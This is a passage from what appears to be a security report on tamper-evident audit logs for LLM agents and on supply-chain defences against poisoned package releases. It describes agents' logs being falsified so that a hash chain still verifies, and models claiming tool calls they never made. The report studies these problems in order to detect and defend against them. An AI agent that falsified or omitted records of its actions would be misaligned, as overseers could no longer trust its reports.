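Checking one event in a long chain can require reading much of the log. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), replaced the chain with a tree that supports the Merkle proofs described earlier. By their figures, the evidence for a single event in a log of 80 million takes up 800 megabytes with a chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

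Schneier and Kelsey trust the server until somebody breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may cheat from the start. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that send events must therefore pass each signed root to independent auditors immediately. The auditors must keep requesting proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. A company investigating a break-in to its own chatbot mainly needs the protection that Schneier and Kelsey offer, while a customer who doubts the company's account needs independent auditors.

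### What an LLM application should record

An investigator has to trace an attack from the input that started it to the damage. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording eight things about each action, including the call the model proposed, the call that ran, its effects and any human approval. They leave out the model's private reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The table applies this approach to the attacks in earlier sections.

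| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Web requests, including their contents | Python sent to Langflow's code validator, with no model involved |
| Prompts and uploaded files | The message that made Langflow's CSV agent run a command |
| Retrieved documents, with their hashes | Which document carried an indirect prompt injection, and whether it has changed since |
| Model output before the framework parses it | Whether the model wrote the argument that vLLM's parser evaluated |
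| Tool calls with their arguments and results | An extra command that the user never requested |
| Files opened and programs started | A path traversal or a new Python startup file |
| Versions and hashes of packages, models and tool definitions | Whether the server ran a poisoned release |

The operating system is a better source than the application for logs of file access and program launches, because an attacker's code can open a file without calling the application's functions.

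Log designers can easily overlook the arguments of tool calls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, so a log that met the minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question.

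Separate, labelled fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the relevant safety check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. They wrote both the failures and the searches, so the benefit may be smaller in real investigations.

### Who signs the record

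Several designs from 2026 sign a record of each agent action. Who holds the signing key determines which attackers a design can withstand.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs tools for the model signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model can't reach. The receipts are meant to expose invented tool calls. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox but didn't, no receipt exists. An attacker running code in the signing program could probably use the key too. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing to a separate process and provides no way to sign the model's own prose, so an application can't mistake the model's description of a tool call for proof of it.

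According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. These signatures let each provider recognise its own output when an application sends it back, but outsiders can't use them to check where the output came from.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes a much stronger attacker, who controls both the agent and the company running it. In its design, called Sello, the service that the agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The attacker can't forge a receipt without the service's key. However, an agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service can sign false ones. Figuera also acknowledges that no services have adopted Sello.

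The measured delays are small compared with a model call, which often takes hundreds of milliseconds. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary JSON logging. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also prepared a signed copy for the blockchain. Creating a 467-byte Sello receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a public log. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory, but still handled about 44,600 events a second. These figures come from different machines and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. *Mandato* (2026), which chains records of signed permissions, gives only a target, which is to delay 95% of automatic decisions by no more than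 5% of a tool's median running time.

### A valid chain of false entries

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the coding assistant aider and made aider falsify its own records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

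Records can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a research coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model looked complete but lacked tool calls.

The researchers also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. A model from another company agreed, but the human reviewers didn't check this finding.

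Their remedy is a second log, written outside the agent program, that records the agent's traffic with the model, the programs it starts and the files it changes. They compared the two logs on 84 new runs, using rules fixed in advance, and found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. People reading an earlier set of records without a second log noticed 37% of alterations. The method depends on stopping the agent from writing to the second log or bypassing it, which the researchers did by isolating the agent's network.

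### After an attacker can run code

Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control, because the server will then record whatever the attacker wants. The attacker can also extend the chain with plausible entries that verify correctly. A log on the server is therefore good evidence only of what the server recorded before the takeover, and only if the server had already sent those entries elsewhere or protected them with keys it then erased.

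Suppose an attacker sends Python to Langflow's code validator. If the server records the request and sends the entry to another machine before running the code, investigators will have the attacker's program, its arrival time and its source address. Many web servers write a log entry only after finishing a request, so the attacker's code has a chance to prevent the entry from being written. If the server sent only a hash of the entry, investigators could prove that the entry had existed but couldn't recover its contents if the attacker deleted it.

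Schneier and Kelsey designed their changing keys for machines without a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine. Most cloud servers have such a connection, so it is simpler to send each log entry to the trusted machine as it occurs. That machine should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones, since an attacker who takes over the server will also control its logging credentials.

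A log written outside the agent program, like the one in *Hearsay*, could still record new programs and model calls after a takeover. It would miss code that only reads keys from the server's memory, because that code starts no program and changes no file. A network log might show the connection that sent the keys out.

Investigators of the break-ins in earlier sections worked mainly from other evidence, such as decoy servers, the attackers' own records and timestamps from GitHub and npm. The tests of tamper-evident agent logs described here used simulated events or controlled runs, so they don't show how much these logs would help after a real break-in.

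### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

A log detailed enough for an investigation may contain employees' questions, extracts from personnel files and passwords that people pasted into a chat. Sending the log to another machine gives attackers another place to steal this data. Deleting logs quickly reduces that risk but can destroy evidence. Mandiant began searching Grafana Labs' logs three weeks after the attack, so a policy of deleting logs after 14 days would have erased those from the day of the attack.

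The operator can put only a hash of each prompt in the chain and store the encrypted prompt separately. In *aiAuthZ*, the system erases the encrypted text after a set period and records the erasure as a new entry. The chain still verifies, and the outcome of each decision remains on record. However, someone who guesses what a short message said can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing it with the stored hash. Adding a random value to the message before hashing, and deleting that value along with the text, prevents this.

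Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive only the keys to those three. The system derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtained the batch key, for instance through a court order, could read every event in the batch. Erasing one event's key doesn't make that event permanently unreadable, because the batch key can recreate it. They add that whether erasing keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends partly on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

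A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of prompts and documents for a few months, and to keep hashes, software versions and tool calls for longer, with personal details removed from the tool calls' arguments. After the text is deleted, an investigator could still see that an agent had opened a password file, but might not be able to tell which message led it to do so.

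## Controls that block a poisoned release or limit what hostile code can reach

A tamper-evident log records an attack but doesn't stop it. Operators can keep some poisoned releases off their machines and set up those machines so that hostile code can steal less.

### Exact versions and hashes

A project that requires agent-framework 1.26 or later accepts any newer release, including one uploaded by an attacker with a stolen publishing token. Requiring exactly 1.26.0 removes most of that risk, but a PyPI version can contain several files, such as a source archive and separate wheels for Windows and Linux. According to bernat.tech, PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a file under the same name, though publishers can add new files to an existing version. The attacker could therefore add a poisoned Linux wheel to a version that people already trusted.

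A lock file with hashes blocks a file added to a release after the lock file was made, because the installer refuses any file whose hash isn't listed. The same check catches a file altered in a cache or company mirror. PyPI points out that a plain list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, doesn't count as a lock file.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody locked, and that file may already be malicious. Locking exact versions also delays security fixes until someone updates the lock. Library authors can't lock exact versions, because two libraries that require different versions of the same package won't install together.

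Build steps also need to be pinned to commit hashes. The Trivy attackers moved version tags to malicious code, which did not affect projects that referred to a step by its commit hash.

### PyPI's 14-day rule

Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, which protects people who don't use hashes. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack that added files to an old release, and suggests that attackers hadn't noticed they could.

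PyPI now rejects new files for a release that is more than 14 days old. The idea dates from January 2024 but stalled because some projects add wheels for a new Python version to a release they have already published. After the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, PyPI's staff took it up again and checked how many projects the rule would affect. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, 56 had published a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. Such projects now have to publish a new version instead. The rule also broke some maintainers' test releases on TestPyPI, PyPI's practice site, according to the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*.

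The rule would not have stopped any of the poisoned releases described earlier, because all of them had new version numbers. Files can also still be added to a release during its first two weeks. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

### Waiting before accepting a release

Malware in a popular package usually lasts only hours, so an installer that ignores new releases for a few days will avoid most of it. This waiting period, or "cooldown", is now a setting in npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, uv, pip and Poetry. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) credits William Woodruff with arguing for cooldowns in November 2025. Eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week.

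Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Santos-Grueiro found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40. A three-day wait should do as well as seven, because no release with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. The sample includes only attacks that were detected and written up, so counting undiscovered malware would make waiting look less effective.

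Against the attacks on AI packages, a 24-hour wait does well:

- PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions after 2 hours 32 minutes, leaving more than 21 hours to spare.
- The two agent-framework versions were available for about 31 and 8 minutes.
- A researcher had published an analysis of the TanStack attack within about half an hour, but a developer whose 24 hours ran out before npm's staff had deleted the files could still have installed one.

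### Who looks at the release first

Delaying installation of a new release works only because someone else examines it in the meantime. If all LiteLLM users had waited a day before installing new releases, PyPI might not have received some of the reports that led it to quarantine the malicious versions.

Security companies that scan new uploads don't wait, which weakens this objection. Help Net Security credits StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with catching the malicious agent-framework versions. But if everyone else waits, detection depends on a few companies and what their tools recognise. Malware that did nothing for its first week would give users no symptoms to report during that time, though a scanner that reads the code might still find it.

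Neglected packages are harder to protect with a waiting period. In May 2022, attackers took over ctx, a Python package last updated in 2014, by registering its maintainer's expired email domain. The malicious version stole Amazon cloud credentials for about ten days, at roughly 2,000 downloads a day, according to bernat.tech. A seven-day wait before installing new releases would have delayed the theft but not prevented it.

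Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period delays urgent fixes as well as attacks. Sonatype sells supply chain security products, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is right on this point. Sonatype also accepts a short waiting period as a fallback.

### How long to wait, and how a wait can fail

Recommended waits before adopting a new release range from three to eight days. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. GitHub bases this on its own review of 21 widely reported attacks and says a wait could have filtered out most of them. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, analysed how long people took to detect the malware listed in GitHub's advisory database and recommends eight days for npm.

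Few projects had set a Dependabot cooldown before GitHub changed the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. None of these had removed it entirely, which suggests that the drawbacks were tolerable.

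The main drawback of delaying new releases is that fixes arrive later. Attackers tried to exploit Langflow's public-flow flaw less than 20 hours after the advisory, so a three-day delay on a patch could be worse than the risk it avoids. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the delay, but it can identify one only if an advisory exists. OpenCode's developers fixed their sign-in flaw without publishing an advisory, so a tool that relies on advisories would have delayed that release as a routine update.

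A waiting period before adopting new releases can also fail unnoticed. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but if no older release fits the project's requirements, they install a newer one anyway. Setting the period explicitly makes pnpm enforce it strictly. For build steps on GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the commit behind a tag, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Tanaka and colleagues found one repository whose owner had mistyped the setting's name, so the setting had no effect.

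### Internal mirrors

A company can run its own package server, stock it with approved versions and point every machine at it. A look-alike package then doesn't install because nobody approved it. The server can also delay new releases, so developers don't have to configure a delay on each laptop. In bernat.tech's guide, the server holds back each release for seven days so that the wider community can find problems first.

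A private mirror of approved packages takes staff time, since somebody has to run the server and answer requests for new packages. A mirror that copies whatever people request gives no protection, and it may keep serving a poisoned file after PyPI has removed the original. Approval helps only if the approver knows more than the developer who asked, and in practice the approver often learns more by waiting another few days.

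### Requiring expected provenance

An installer can refuse a release that lacks the provenance earlier releases had. This targets attackers who have stolen a token but can't run the project's build workflow. The optional pnpm setting described earlier flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied. All 17 come from the five attacks on packages that already published provenance.

Even the count of 17 overstates the protection. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have passed the check with 15 of them by adding evidence, such as provenance from their own repository, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not whose it is. A stricter policy that names the expected repository and workflow would stop this substitution, but the TanStack attack showed that it doesn't stop malware published from inside the right workflow.

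The policy does complement a wait. The five releases that might have outlived a one-day wait are among the 17 it flags.

The policy also requires users to write exceptions carefully. pnpm's check rejects version 0.30.4 of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, which attackers published after taking over the package. It also rejects the genuine 0.30.3, which a maintainer published by hand. A developer who exempted the whole package to install 0.30.3 would have let in 0.30.4 too. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempt whole packages, and advises exempting an exact version instead.

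### Installing an independent rebuild

Other organisations, which SLSA calls rebuilders, can build a package from its public source code on their own machines and offer the result for download. A user who installs that copy avoids anything an attacker added during or after the original build. This protects against attacks like those on TanStack and LiteLLM, where the malware was not in the project's source code.

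A rebuilt copy has to match the published one byte for byte only if people use it to check the original, not if they install the rebuilt copy directly.

Linux distributions have long worked in a similar way. A new version of a library reaches Debian's users only after a Debian maintainer has packaged it, and it normally spends 2 to 10 days in the "unstable" branch before moving to "testing". Users therefore get new versions later and have fewer packages to choose from. Rebuilding also does not remove malware that is already in the source, and users have to trust the rebuilder's machines instead of the project's.

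### Build machines that last for one job

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells managed development environments, told Help Net Security that builds should run in environments that are deleted after each job. Deleting the environment removes anything malware leaves behind, such as the background service in the LiteLLM attack. If each job has a machine to itself, malware also can't read the secrets of other jobs running at the same time.

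Temporary build machines don't prevent theft during a job, because the theft takes only seconds. TanStack's releases ran on GitHub's temporary machines, and the attacker got from one to the next through the shared build cache. A release build therefore shouldn't restore a cache that less trusted jobs can write to, even though it then has to download its packages again.

If a scanner such as Trivy runs in a separate job, on its own machine with no publishing rights, a poisoned version of it can reach the source code and little else.

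### Why short-lived credentials didn't stop the attackers

Paulsen also recommends credentials that expire within an hour. A stolen token is then useless to an attacker who tries it later. Attackers used an old stolen token to publish the second pair of malicious Ultralytics releases, and probably used one in the LiteLLM attack too.

Short-lived tokens give little protection against malware that doesn't need to come back later, such as the TanStack and agent-framework malware. The stolen TanStack identity token was less than five minutes old when npm received the first malicious versions. A lifetime short enough to prevent that would also have interrupted genuine releases. The agent-framework malware requested new tokens from Azure, so it could have replaced an expired one with another request. IT-Administrator reports a similar warning from OpenSourceMalware researchers, who consider short-lived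 tokens valuable to an attacker who takes them immediately.

A credential's permissions matter more than its lifetime while malware is still running. If an Azure machine's identity can read only one storage folder, malware may still obtain a token for Key Vault, but the token gives no access to anything in the vault. Setting permissions this narrow takes time, and teams tend to grant broad ones when something breaks.

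Projects can also require a person to approve each publication. PyPI recommends this for trusted publishing, where GitHub can hold the publishing step until a maintainer approves it. This check is weakened because a maintainer who is expecting a release will probably approve it.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Limiting a build machine's outbound connections to a short list of approved addresses would have stopped the agent-framework malware from sending stolen data to webhook.site and the LiteLLM malware from sending it to a look-alike domain. It would also have stopped the malicious mistralai package from downloading its second program.

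Attackers can get around an allowlist of outbound addresses by using an address that has to be on it. The Trivy malware's fallback was to create a public repository on GitHub, which most build machines need to reach. TanStack's release workflow had to be able to publish to npm, and the attackers used that access to publish malicious releases. An allowlist of domain names also can't distinguish a company's own GitHub account from an attacker's.

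Network access is harder to restrict for running applications than for builds. A chatbot that answers from internal documents may need to reach only its database and one model provider. An agent that browses the web needs to reach almost any site, so an operator might put the browsing tool on a separate machine that holds no secrets. Operators should also block access to the cloud metadata service for programs that don't need it.

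An allowlist does not stop data from leaving in an ordinary reply. For example, an attacker who reads a file through path traversal receives its contents in the response to their own request.

### Keeping secrets away from the framework

A framework is a less attractive target if it holds no valuable keys. Langflow, for example, could call models through a gateway on another machine, using a virtual key with a small budget. Someone who ran code on the Langflow server would get that one capped key instead of access to the company's accounts with every model provider. The gateway would hold the provider keys, so it would need the most protection.

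Running each service under its own account limits what malware can read on a shared machine. Linux normally lets a program read another program's environment variables only if both run under the same account or the reader is root. The agent-framework malware tried to read the variables of up to 300 other programs, and it would have found much less if each service had had its own account.

The framework still needs access to the documents it searches and the tools it calls, and an attacker who controls the process can use them as the application does. Read-only database accounts and tools limited to one user's records reduce the damage such an attacker can do. Sandboxes for model-written code restrict access in the same way, but only for that code.

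The case for these last four controls rests on how individual pieces of malware behaved, not on a replay of many past attacks like the one that supports the waiting period.

### Controls and classes of attack

The last row stands for the repairs described earlier, such as requiring a login, parsing text instead of running it, and checking resolved paths.

| Control | Release uploaded with a stolen token | Release from a hijacked build | Flaw that lets an attacker run code | Path traversal |
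|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions locked with hashes | stops it, unless someone locked the bad version | same | no protection; can keep a flawed version in use | same |
| PyPI's 14-day rule | stops only files added to old versions | same | none | none |
| One-day wait | would have stopped 36 of 41 past releases | probably, judging by TanStack | none; can delay a fix | same |
| Mirror of approved versions | stops it, unless someone approves the bad version | same | none; can delay a fix | same |
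| Provenance policy | works if earlier releases had provenance | passes the malware | none | none |
| Independent rebuild | stops it if the source is clean | same | none | none |
| Single-use build machines | remove leftover malware but don't prevent theft | same, if no shared cache | little, since most targets are running servers | little |
| Short-lived credentials with few rights | limit later use and reach | limit reach, but not immediate use | limit reach | limit the value of a stolen key |
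| Outgoing allowlist | blocks many thefts and downloads | same, but the registry stays reachable | blocks some thefts | none for files returned in a reply |
| Secrets kept elsewhere | less to steal | less to steal | less to steal | fewer files worth reading |
| Repairing the flaw | none | none | closes that route | closes that route |
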